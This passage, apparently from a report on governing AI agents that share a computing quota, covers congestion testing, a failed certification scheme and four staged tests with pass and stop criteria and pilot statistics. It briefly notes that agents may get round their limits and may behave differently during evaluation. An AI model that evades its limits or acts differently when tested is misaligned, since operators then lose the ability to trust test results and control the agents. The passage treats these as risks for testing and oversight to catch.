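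The better limit therefore depends on whether the agents act together, which the operator can measure by running a congestion game with its own agents and alerts. The operator would still need the server's logs to find out how often such alerts occur. If the agents responded at different times in the game, the operator could choose the higher limit with more confidence. If they all responded at once, the operator could stagger the alerts and run the game again.

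A measure can even increase the loss it is meant to prevent. Chan and colleagues describe TRUSTe, which certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. A 2009 study found that websites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than those without one. A certificate for safe AI agents could do similar damage if customers relied on it instead of making their own checks. Bengio and colleagues note that evidence on how well AI risk management works in practice is still limited, so proposals for new measures should include a way to test how well they work.

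### Testing in stages

An operator can collect some of the missing evidence, while limiting the damage from mistakes, by following the four test stages Reid and colleagues recommend. If the results of one stage contradict those of the stage before, they advise finding out why before going further. They let each organisation decide what level of risk is acceptable.

The table gives possible criteria for an operator whose agents share a computing quota and who will tolerate an overload on at most 5% of days. The sandbox is an isolated copy of the working environment.

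| Stage | Advance if | Stop if |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | The agents understand the task, and rewording the prompt does not reverse the result | The agents overload the quota under every limit that would leave them useful |
| Sandbox | The limits hold when testers add a malfunctioning agent or cut communication | One agent's fault disables the others, or an agent gets round its limit |
| Pilot | Overloads are no more common than in the sandbox, even after supervision drops to its normal level | Overloads are clearly more common than in the sandbox, or one causes harm that nobody can undo |
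| Monitored deployment | The overload rate stays below 5% as the operator adds users | The rate rises above 5%, in which case the operator restores the last version that worked |

A failure in simulation should rarely end a project, because the operator can easily change the prompt or the limit and try again. Success in simulation justifies only a move to the sandbox, where a mistake still does no harm. The operator should write down the criteria before each stage begins, partly so that a nervous team can't keep asking for one more test.

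The operator needs to compare the pilot with the sandbox as well as set a pass mark. Suppose that the agents overloaded the quota on 2% of days in the sandbox. At that rate, a 30-day pilot has a 45% chance of at least one overload, so one would be unremarkable. Three or more would have only about a 2% chance, so if that happened the operator should look for a difference between the sandbox and real work. Thirty days without an overload would be reassuring but not conclusive, because the failure rate could still be as high as 9.5% at 95% confidence. Bringing that limit below 5% would take 59 days without an overload, assuming that the days are independent.

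Pilots can also understate the risk of congestion. If a firm plans to run 200 agents on a shared quota but pilots only 20, each agent's share is ten times larger and the quota is unlikely to run out. The firm should cut the quota to a tenth for the pilot. Even then, a small group may overload its quota more often than a large one would, because random peaks in demand are larger relative to group size. Group size makes little difference, however, if all the agents respond to the same signals in the same way.

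Agents should be tested in the sandbox again after any change to their model or status report. IMDA's May 2026 framework likewise recommends managing changes carefully, because small ones can have outsized effects. The six cyber agencies add that agents may behave differently during evaluation, which is another reason to keep monitoring them after testing.

Reid and colleagues wrote their guide for organisations that control all the agents. When agents from many firms use one service, nobody can take the whole population through these stages, but the service can still control access. It could open a separate channel to a few firms with a low limit on total requests, then raise the limit as long as overloads stay rare. A regulator could similarly apply a rule to one sector first and announce which results would lead it to extend or repeal the rule. If the rule also had an expiry date, officials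 would have to produce those results to renew it.
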